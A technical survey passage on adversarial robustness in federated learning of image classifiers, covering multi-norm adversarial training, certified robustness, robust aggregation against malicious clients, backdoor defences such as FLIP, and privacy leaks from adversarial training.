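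Now suppose that $x_0$ points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. This could be a +1 input after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a −1 input after the $\ell_1$ attack. The two look the same, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, any model's error is at least 1/2, so no model does better than one that always gives the same answer.

The theorem depends on this distribution and on attackers with at least these budgets. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and describe other settings in which a non-linear model can resist both attacks. They also prove a similar result for rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, hiding it among the weak ones. In that case, the average error is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$.

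The conflict is much milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, and it had 71.0% accuracy under that attack. When the attacker could also choose an $\ell_1$ change of up to 7.84, accuracy fell to 16.4%. A model trained on rotations and shifts had no robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes. A model trained on both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them. Without the conflict, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack of a model trained only on that attack. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, far less than leaving an attack out of training did.

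### Training on several attacks

Researchers usually measure protection against several kinds of attack by union accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training for this. Both generate an adversarial example with each attack. The first trains on all of the examples, minimising the average loss, while the second trains only on the one with the highest loss.

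Both methods run each attack separately. Maini and colleagues instead let a single attack choose among the norms at every step, a method they call multi steepest descent:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Derive three possible moves from it. The $\ell_\infty$ move changes every value by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ move follows the gradient for a fixed distance, and the $\ell_1$ move changes only a few values where the gradient is largest.
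3. Bring each result back within the limit for its norm.
4. Compute the loss for all three, keep the one with the highest loss, and continue from there.

If $v_p$ is the move for norm $p$ and $\Pi_p$ the projection onto its limit, one step is

$$\delta^{(j+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(w, x+\delta_p, y), \qquad \delta_p = \Pi_p\left(\delta^{(j)} + v_p(\delta^{(j)})\right)$$

The table gives results for the CIFAR-10 limits above and for MNIST limits of 0.3, 2 and 10.

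| Training | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 3.7% | 83.3% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 0.4% | 90.2% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 0.0% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Average over attacks | 34.9% | 84.6% | 40.6% |
| Worst attack | 42.1% | 81.0% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 81.1% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent had three times the union accuracy of $\ell_\infty$ training, while its accuracy was only 2.2 points lower on clean data and 2.7 points lower under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The simpler methods were less predictable, since training on the worst attack did better on MNIST and averaging did better on CIFAR-10. They were also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for worst-attack training gave more than 40% union accuracy, whereas about 40% of the settings for multi steepest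 descent gave more than 50%. Easy tuning matters even more in a federation, where nobody can look at the data.

Gradient masking explains part of the problem on MNIST. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that $\ell_\infty$ training makes the first layer filter out values below a threshold. An $\ell_1$ attacker can raise a few pixels well above the threshold, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses it, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Maini and colleagues' averaging model had 66.5% accuracy under $\ell_1$ PGD but 45.4% under an attack that needs no gradients. With multi steepest descent, accuracy was almost the same under both attacks, at 70.4% and 70.7%.

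An attacker can also mix alterations. Tramèr and Boneh rotated and shifted images by a fraction of the permitted amount and used the rest of the allowance for $\ell_\infty$ noise. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on both alterations, accuracy fell from 65.7% under the worse of the two to 56.0% under the mixture. On MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise did much less damage, as their theory predicts for models that are roughly linear near each image.

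### The cost of each added attack

Training on one ten-step attack takes 11 passes per batch, counting a forward and a backward run as one pass. With three such attacks, the client needs 30 passes just to generate the examples. Training on the worst example adds one pass, plus a little work to compare losses, and training on all three adds three, so the total is 31 to 33 passes. The hypothetical phone that needed 22 minutes per round with one attack would need more than an hour with three.

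Multi steepest descent needs only one gradient per step, but it also runs the network forward three times to compare the candidates. If a backward run takes twice as long as a forward run, the three extra forward runs take as long as one full pass, so each step takes two passes and the total is 21. If the two runs take equally long, which is closer to the truth when a client needs no gradients for the weights, the total is about 26. The phone would spend 42 to 52 minutes per round.

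Maini and colleagues write that their methods have the same computational complexity as standard adversarial training. This is true only if constant factors are ignored, and they matter a great deal for a client on a phone. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used far more than ten steps. The simpler methods took 140 attack steps per batch across the three norms, and multi steepest descent took 50, which comes to about 100 passes or more.

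Leaving out an attack that the others already cover saves computation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that Croce and Hein found that training on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks also protects against $\ell_2$ attacks. Two attacks of ten steps each take 21 or 22 passes. Croce and Hein saved more computation by fine-tuning a model that was already robust in one norm.

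Another way is to use one attack per batch, which brings the total back to about 11 passes however many attacks there are. This saves the most when there are many attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression as well as attacks under the three norms. At ten steps each, running all of them would take more than 200 passes per batch.

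When a model is trained on different attacks in turn, training on one can undo the protection gained from another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 model on individual attacks, with three passes over the data for each, and the losses in robust accuracy outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved protection against most of the others, but training on most of the others weakened protection against norm-bounded attacks. Their method therefore chooses attacks by a score that is higher when training on an attack lowers the loss on it and on the others, with a bonus for rarely used attacks. They report better overall robustness with little computation.

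### Union robustness in 2025 and 2026

Progress since Maini and colleagues' work has been modest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start from one model trained against $\ell_1$ attacks and another trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They train a curved path of weights between the two and take several models from it as "experts". Small routers then send each input to one expert at each of the layers that matter most for robustness. Its union accuracy was 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points higher on ImageNet-100 than that of the best of the earlier methods they tested, which included multi steepest descent.

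*S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far for a small network on CIFAR-10. It adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an existing method for several norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on more than one norm on full-size ImageNet, using $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks together for 100 passes over about 1.28 million images, with ten steps for the $\ell_\infty$ attack. That much computation would be too much for the clients in most federations.

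Many models considered robust are protected against attacks in only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. Models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks.

### Attacks that training left out

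No list of attacks is complete, so it matters how well a model resists alterations it wasn't trained on. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the three norms, these included colour changes, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions and JPEG-based alterations. None of the models had been trained on all nine types.

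Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the attack in question:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the model under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}$$

The score is a model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, so a model with 30% accuracy where the specialist has 60% scores 50. The best average over the 180 attacks was 67.76, but no model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. Every model therefore had at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes is 10%. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest. No model scored above 38.48 on elastic distortions or 50.35 on small pixel movements.

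The model with the best average was trained on all three norms with extra data. The second-best model, at 65.44, was trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks but with a million artificial images. A model trained on all three norms without extra data scored 63.54. Extra data may therefore improve average protection about as much as training on more kinds of attack, although these models also differ in other ways. In a separate experiment, extra data raised the average but barely improved the worst case.

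Dai and colleagues also found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally resisted the range of attacks better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Larger models do tend to be more robust within a single perturbation set, as the FedProphet experiments showed. A federation of weak devices may therefore lose less by using a small network if unfamiliar attacks are likely. But the ResNet comparison used only CIFAR-10, and the larger networks may have needed more data.

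### What a certificate guarantees

All the accuracies so far were measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate proves that no alteration within a given perturbation set changes the model's answer for a given image. Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain a certificate. It replaces each pixel value with the range it could take, then calculates layer by layer the lowest and highest value that each neuron could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the set can succeed.

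The ranges are wider than necessary, so an image without a certificate may still be robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the verifier can prove correct and robust, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certificate applies only within its perturbation set. For a new image, it can prove that the model's answer stays the same throughout that set, but not that the answer is correct.

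*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, which trains models for certified robustness in several norms. It computes bounds for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ alterations, trains on the worse of the two, and adds a penalty when the safety margins for the two norms differ. Clients with an existing $\ell_\infty$-certified model could fine-tune it in a fifth of the training time. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for limits of 8/255, 0.5 and 1.

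| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE by fine-tuning | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Covering a second norm raised union accuracy from 3.5% to 26.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only about two points. But every model with any union robustness misclassified about half or more of the unaltered images. Maini and colleagues' model had 81.1% clean accuracy and withstood attacks on 47.0% of images, with an $\ell_1$ limit 12 times as large. A federation that wants proof of robustness instead of test results would have to accept many more errors on unaltered images.

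CURE also gave some protection against alterations it had not trained on. The certified share for rotations of up to 10 degrees rose from 27.8% with $\ell_\infty$ training to 34.2%. For 2 × 2 patches, in a version trained with smaller limits, it rose from 0% to 10.1%, and a simpler variant that splits each batch between the two norms reached 16.0%. Jiang and colleagues state that CURE from scratch had the best average over three combinations of rotation, shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness, but in their table it averages 32.9%, compared with 34.9% for simply adding the two losses. Training for several norms seems to help with unfamiliar alterations, but CURE has no clear advantage over the simpler methods.

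### FedRobust: one distortion per client

Federated learning offers a natural reason to look beyond small changes to individual pixels, because clients often use different cameras or scanners. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, assume that each device distorts all of its images in the same way. Client $k$ turns an image $x$ into $\Lambda_k x + \delta_k$, where the matrix $\Lambda_k$ can mix and rescale pixel values and the vector $\delta_k$ adds a fixed pattern. Changes in brightness, contrast and blur all have this form, known as an affine shift. Training looks for the distortion that hurts each client most:

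$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{\Lambda_k,\delta_k}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(w, \Lambda_k x_i^k+\delta_k, y_i^k) - \lambda\lVert\Lambda_k-I\rVert_F^2 - \lambda\lVert\delta_k\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $m$ is the number of images each holds, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the $\ell_2$ norm of a matrix's entries, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty for large distortions.

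Their algorithm, FedRobust, saves work by carrying the distortion over from one batch to the next:

1. The client moves $\Lambda_k$ and $\delta_k$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. After a set number of such steps it uploads the weights, and the server averages them. The distortion stays on the client.

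In the experiments, clients took two steps on the distortion for every step on the weights, so each batch needed about three passes instead of the 11 for PGD-10. This is close to the fourfold speedup that Reisizadeh and colleagues report over federated training with PGD-10. But the matrix for CIFAR-10 has 3,072² entries, which take about 38 MB of memory at 4 bytes each. A full matrix for a 224 × 224 colour photograph would take about 90 GB, so larger images would need a simpler description of the distortion.

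Reisizadeh and colleagues tested FedRobust with ten clients that held 5,000 images each. Under the worst affine shifts, it was up to 54 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging on CIFAR-10, and it beat PGD training in most comparisons. They also attacked the models with 100 steps of $\ell_2$-bounded PGD, which alters each image separately. FedRobust matched the robustness of PGD training in almost all cases, although it was not trained on that attack.

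This is the opposite of what Tramèr and Boneh's results might suggest, but the two perturbation sets overlap more than they appear to. One group of CIFAR-10 tests limited $\lVert\Lambda-I\rVert_F$ to 0.4. Because the identity matrix has 3,072 ones on its diagonal, this limit allows a uniform contrast change of only 0.7%. But if the matrix concentrates the whole change in one direction, it can add a pattern whose $\ell_2$ norm is up to 40% of the image's. The worst affine shifts may therefore resemble $\ell_2$ attacks more than they resemble the effects of using a different camera. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not report tests with $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ attacks, rotations or patches, so their results show transfer between two related kinds of alteration but not broader robustness.

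### Different attacks on different clients

Little federated research has trained against more than one kind of perturbation. FedProphet, FedDynAT, CalFAT and DBFAT each use a single perturbation set, and Hong and colleagues likewise transferred only robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks between clients. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues noted that clients may face different kinds of attack, and described whether federated adversarial training can give them different kinds of robustness as "still under explored". Published answers still appear to be scarce, so predictions have to rely on experiments with pooled data.

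If some clients trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and others against $\ell_1$ attacks or rotations, each would do 11 passes per batch instead of 31 or more. But Wang and colleagues found that training on one attack can weaken protection against another, so the clients' updates would probably conflict, adding to the client drift that non-IID data already cause.

Averaging might not reconcile the updates either. When a server averages two clients' weights, the result lies on the straight line between them. Zhang and Wang joined their $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ models by a curve instead, and had to train its middle against all three norms to make the models along it robust. Federated clients start each round from the same weights, so their models would be closer together than two trained separately. Short rounds might keep them close enough for averaging to work, but would increase communication.

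## Attacks on the training process and on privacy

Most research on federated adversarial training assumes that clients train as instructed. Qi and colleagues point out that few studies consider Byzantine clients, which upload arbitrary updates instead.

Adversarial training cannot stop these clients, because it runs on hardware they control. According to Raj and colleagues, a malicious participant can choose the loss function, the learning rate and the number of local passes, or replace the update. The server receives only weights, which don't show whether the client used PGD. In ordinary federated averaging, a single client can move the average any distance by uploading large enough values, however carefully the others have trained. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) therefore lists making adversarial training useful against anything other than adversarial examples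 as an open challenge.

### Robust aggregation

The usual defence replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Zizzo and colleagues tested three such rules in 2020. Below, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the rule should withstand.

- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. It keeps the one update with the lowest total and ignores the rest.
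- Trimmed mean treats each weight separately. It finds the median of the clients' values and averages the $n-2f$ values closest to it.
- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to pick $n-2f$ updates, then combines these by trimmed mean.

Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan all discard much of what honest clients send. With 51 clients, of which up to $f$ = 24 may be malicious, Krum keeps one client's update and trimmed mean averages three values per weight. Bulyan starts from 27 updates, but it can withstand at most 12 malicious clients out of 51.

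The rules work best when honest updates are close together. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) uses a standard definition that makes this precise. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any set $H$ of $n-f$ honest clients whose updates $v_i$ have the mean $\bar v_H$,

$$\lVert F(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v_H\rVert^2 \le \kappa\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert v_i-\bar v_H\rVert^2$$

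The sum measures how much the honest clients disagree. The more they disagree, the further the attackers can move the result, and if they all sent the same update, the attackers could not move it. Zhu and colleagues found that client drift grows with the strength of the attacks used in training. Robust aggregation should therefore protect an adversarially trained federation less well than an ordinary one, though this is an inference from two separate results.

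Robust aggregation can also increase errors when nobody is attacking. *FedRAD* (2021) compared several rules without malicious clients. With IID data, plain averaging, the median and Multi-Krum (which averages several of Krum's top choices) all had error rates of 5% to 6%. With very uneven data, the error rate was 9% for plain averaging, 41% for Multi-Krum and 81% for the median. The likely reason, given in *ByzFL* (2025), is that honest updates from unusual data look like outliers. The remedy in *ByzFL* is to make the updates more alike before applying the rule, for example by replacing each one with an average of its nearest neighbours.

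In adversarial training, a discarded client may be the only one that has trained the model to resist attacks on a certain class. Zizzo and colleagues warned that heavy trimming might damage robustness, and they did not settle whether a federation can resist both malicious clients and adversarial examples.

### Malicious clients during adversarial training

Zizzo and colleagues tested this in their set-up with 51 clients, using the largest number of malicious clients that each rule should withstand (24 for Krum and trimmed mean, 12 for Bulyan). Against trimmed mean and Bulyan, the malicious clients sent updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones but consistently pushed the model in a harmful direction. Against Krum, they used the gradient-masking attack described earlier. The table gives clean and robust accuracy.

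| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.1% / 90.9% | | 88.7% / 69.4% | |
| Trimmed mean | 99.0% / 92.8% | 94.0% / 46.2% | 85.1% / 69.1% | 70.0% / 50.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.1% / 92.7% | 96.6% / 79.0% | 88.9% / 70.0% | 78.1% / 60.1% |
| Krum, ordinary PGD test | 97.4% / 81.8% | 88.4% / 82.0% | 85.5% / 70.0% | 77.3% / 67.4% |
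| Krum, better test | | 88.4% / 0.3% | | 77.3% / 4.2% |

Without attackers, trimmed mean and Bulyan produced models about as robust as plain averaging did, so the feared conflict did not appear. But these clients had similar data, and their models had almost no time to drift apart, which is the easiest case for robust aggregation.

Under attack, trimmed mean lost half of its robust accuracy on MNIST but only five points of clean accuracy, so a server that monitored only clean accuracy could easily have underestimated the damage. The 46.2% is also the highest value during training, and robustness fell quickly afterwards. Bulyan did much better, but it faced half as many attackers, so the results do not show that it is better against the same number. Krum's result was the most misleading, because the model still looked robust under ordinary PGD.

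### Rounds with a malicious majority

Robust aggregation can fail completely if malicious clients outnumber honest ones in a round, which can happen by chance when the server selects only a few clients. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) simulated 500 clients, 35% of them malicious, with five taking part in each round. Its median-based rule could withstand two malicious clients per round, but random selection would pick three or more in about 23% of rounds. Even if only 10% of all clients were malicious, this would happen in about eight of every 1,000 rounds.

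In the simulation, the attackers waited until the model was nearly finished. They then replaced it with one that looked robust under PGD but had a hidden weakness, either masked gradients or a backdoor with a faint trigger. To detect this, the server tests each new model on held-out images and also computes certificates. The method resembles interval bound propagation but tracks how the values of different neurons vary together, which gives tighter ranges. From these ranges the server calculates a certifiable loss,

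$$\max\left(0,\ \max_{q\ne y}(z_q-z_y)\right)$$

This is the largest amount by which any wrong class's score $z_q$ could exceed the correct class's score $z_y$ under any allowed alteration. The server skips the round if an accuracy falls below 90% of its previous value or the certifiable loss changes by more than 10%.

| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Certifiable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
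| MNIST, honest | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.15 |
| MNIST, masked gradients | 95.2% | 0% | 8,500 |
| MNIST, backdoor | 94.1% | 0% | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 40.2% | 60.0% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, masked gradients | 44.2% | 0% | 2.1 million |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 32.5% | 41.0% | 1.14 |

Under PGD alone, the models with masked gradients look better than those without, but the certificates immediately reveal the masking. The certificates in the table cover smaller changes than the PGD attacks (0.1 instead of 0.25 on MNIST, and 1/255 instead of 8/255 on CIFAR-10) because even the models without masking had no certified accuracy at the larger bounds. The certifiable loss still separated the two groups at those bounds.

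Zizzo and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who knew exactly which images the server would certify. On MNIST, the attack stalled at 500 images after 72 hours of computation, half the number the server used. The malicious model also became more truly robust as the attacker had to match more images. On CIFAR-10, the attack did not produce a working model.

The defence adds no work for clients, but the server needs thousands of labelled images of its own, which many federations would not have. The networks were also small. Because each check compares the model only with the previous round, attackers who controlled several rounds in a row could lower accuracy gradually, by 10% per round and 41% over five rounds. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot coordinate over multiple rounds.

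Newer work tries to reduce the disagreement between honest clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, clients share the layers that extract features and keep their own final layers, so differences between their data affect the shared part less. The paper analyzes malicious updates but not altered inputs. Lorica, by Qi and colleagues, has a similar structure but also uses adversarial training. Its server groups similar adapters before combining them, partly to limit the influence of malicious clients.

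### FLIP: training against likely triggers

One form of adversarial training does work against malicious clients. In FLIP, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), honest clients guess what trigger an attacker might have planted and train the model to ignore it.

1. A client receives the current model and picks a pair of classes, such as cat and dog.
2. It searches for the smallest patch that makes the model label its cat images as dogs. The patch consists of a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to cover, and a pattern $\delta$. The altered image is $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta$, and the search minimises $L(x', \text{dog}) + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1$, where $\alpha$ controls how strongly it favours small patches.
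3. If the client has more than five images of each class, it also searches in the other direction.
4. It adds the patches to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on these and the original images together.
5. The server averages all updates as usual, including the malicious ones.
6. The finished model declines to answer when its highest class probability is below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4.

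Searching every pair of classes would take too long, so each client first quickly estimates how hard it is to turn one class into another. It then focuses on the pairs that are furthest apart, where training can improve the model most.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with 100 clients whose data were non-IID. Ten took part in each round, four of them malicious. In the harder test, the attackers took part in every round once the model had converged. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

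| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 100% | 80.4% / 100% | 77.8% / 84.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 98.5% / 100% | 84.6% / 100% | 75.2% / 91.8% |
| Bulyan with Krum | 98.2% / 94.0% | 82.2% / 99.5% | 68.6% / 97.3% |
| Krum | 97.6% / 0.1% | 73.2% / 20.0% | 40.3% / 18.8% |
| FLIP | 96.6% / 1.9% | 73.0% / 17.7% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

FLIP lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points on MNIST, 7.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.6 on CIFAR-10. Krum did about as well as FLIP on the two easier datasets, although Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences failed in this test. FLIP was clearly better on CIFAR-10, where Krum lost almost half of its clean accuracy. In an easier test, where each attacker took part only once, most aggregation rules stopped the backdoor without FLIP's loss of accuracy.

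Both the training and the threshold contribute to the result. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 83.1% of images with the threshold alone, 52.5% with the training alone and 22.9% with both. The training alone lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so most of the lost accuracy came from the model declining to answer. The training depends on finding good triggers. In the easier test, training on random patches did not reduce the backdoor's success rate, while training on FLIP's reconstructed patches reduced it from 80.5% to 7.8%. Training on the attacker's real trigger would have reduced it to 2.6%.

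The experiments cover only fixed patches, leaving triggers such as reflections to future work. Honest clients were in the majority except in a small test with one honest and one malicious client. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about FLIP and planted reconstructed triggers of their own. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on only 14.0% of images, but accuracy on clean images fell to 60.1%, so the attackers still did considerable damage.

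FLIP also comes with a proof, for a model with a single layer and a federation of one honest and one malicious client. If the defence changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ changes from $L$ to $L'$, where

$$\min_t (x\,\Delta W)_t - (x\,\Delta W)_y \;\le\; L'-L \;\le\; \max_t (x\,\Delta W)_t - (x\,\Delta W)_y$$

Zhang and colleagues call FLIP provably effective when the lower bound, summed over images with the trigger, is at least zero. But $y$ is one of the classes $t$, so the lower bound is never above zero. The proof can therefore show at most that FLIP does not make the backdoor stronger, and evidence that FLIP weakens it has to come from the experiments.

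### Ordinary adversarial training and backdoors

Whether ordinary adversarial training helps against backdoors depends on how well the trigger matches the perturbation set. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models on pooled CIFAR-10 data that included poisoned images. One trigger was a small checkerboard patch, and another was a faint picture blended over the whole image.

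| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Adversarial, small pixel movements | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Swapping the two kinds of training worked much less well. Against patches, $\ell_\infty$ training made the backdoor succeed more often as $\varepsilon$ rose, until it succeeded every time at 12/255. The backdoor stopped working only at 16/255, when clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. The usual bound of 8/255 lies in the range where training strengthens the backdoor, which partly explains why earlier work had found that adversarial training has this effect. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) draws the same conclusion from five studies.

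Gao and colleagues then trained on both kinds of alteration together. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by about 20 points.

Some models respond to trigger-like patterns that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for these in five adversarially trained ImageNet models. In models trained with small perturbations, it consistently found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. Stronger adversarial training did not reliably give more protection, since another type of trigger worked 20% of the time on a model trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 1, but 60% on one trained with perturbations of up to 3.

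These results probably overstate the benefit in a federation. Gao and colleagues altered every training image, including the poisoned ones, which made the trigger harder to learn. A malicious client would leave its poisoned images unaltered. Honest clients have no poisoned images to alter, so they would have to guess the trigger, as they do in FLIP.

### Leaks of training data

Adversarial training can also make it easier to extract private information from a model. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six methods of robust training and found that all six made it easier to tell whether a given record was in the training set.

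*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains that a robust model learns to keep its predictions stable when a training example is changed slightly, but this stability extends only partly to new examples. The model therefore behaves differently on data it has seen, which can reveal whether an example was used in training. A client with few examples may be especially exposed to this risk, since a model is more likely to memorise that client's data.

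In federated learning, the server may also be able to reconstruct images from a client's update. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022) showed that adversarial training makes this easier. An update mixes the contributions of all images in a batch. In the last layer, each image's features contribute to the gradient for its own class in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class. PGD perturbs each image to lower $p$. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, the image's contribution becomes seven times as large and is easier to separate from the others.

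Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the features of 5,000 ImageNet photographs from batches of 256. With a ResNet-18, they recovered the features of about 3,500 almost perfectly after adversarial training, compared with fewer than 1,000 after ordinary training. They could then reconstruct recognisable pictures from many of the features. Larger perturbations in training made the leak worse. The recovered pictures show the perturbed images, which look almost the same as the originals.

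The test assumes a malicious server, a single training step per upload and no two images of the same class in a batch. Zhang and colleagues write that the last assumption generally holds for random batches, but 256 random images from 1,000 classes will almost certainly include some that share a class. About three quarters of the images would still be the only one of their class. A hospital that sorts scans into two or three classes would have many images per class in a batch, which should make this attack much harder. Making several passes over the data between uploads should have the same effect.

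A federation can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. But Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan all need to compare individual updates. Hiding these updates from the server to protect privacy therefore makes it harder to screen out malicious clients.

### Fed-Safe: adversarial training with differential privacy

In *Fed-Safe*, Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023) tried to get robustness without the loss of privacy. Clients train on clean data, limit the size of their weights to $C$ and add random noise before uploading. If every client has at least $m$ examples, replacing one example can change the upload by at most $2C/m$, and clients scale the noise to hide a change of that size. The server then generates adversarial examples, trains the averaged model on them and adds more noise before sending the model back. Clients also avoid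 the PGD steps, but the server needs images to perturb.

Darzi and colleagues tested the system with three clients on brain scans and pathology images. They measured how often an attack by one client changed a model's answer, both on the attacker's own copy of the model and on average across clients.

| Images and attack size | Adversarial training, own copy / average | Fed-Safe, own copy / average |
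|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 0.012 | 22% / 9% | 22% / 8% |
| Brain scans, 0.05 | 46% / 27% | 41% / 15% |
| Pathology, 0.012 | 43% / 12% | 47% / 10% |
| Pathology, 0.05 | 54% / 32% | 65% / 34% |

Fed-Safe did better than adversarial training on brain scans, but it did worse on both measures under the larger attack on pathology images. In a separate comparison, differential privacy itself reduced the average attack success rate from 12.2% to 9.6% on pathology images and from 6.4% to 0.3% on brain scans.

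Darzi and colleagues do not report clean accuracy, which makes these success rates hard to interpret. The rates measure only how often an attack changes the model's answer, so a model that gave every scan the same diagnosis would appear perfectly robust. Noise could lower the success rate simply by making the model less useful. Darzi and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy can reduce clean accuracy but leave this for further study. They also give no value for the privacy budget, which determines how strong the guarantee is. How much accuracy Fed-Safe loses and how much protection it provides are therefore both unknown.

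Gao and colleagues tested differentially private training as a defence against backdoors and found large losses in accuracy. Without adversarial training, it lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 70.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 76% to about 24% with most of the attacks.
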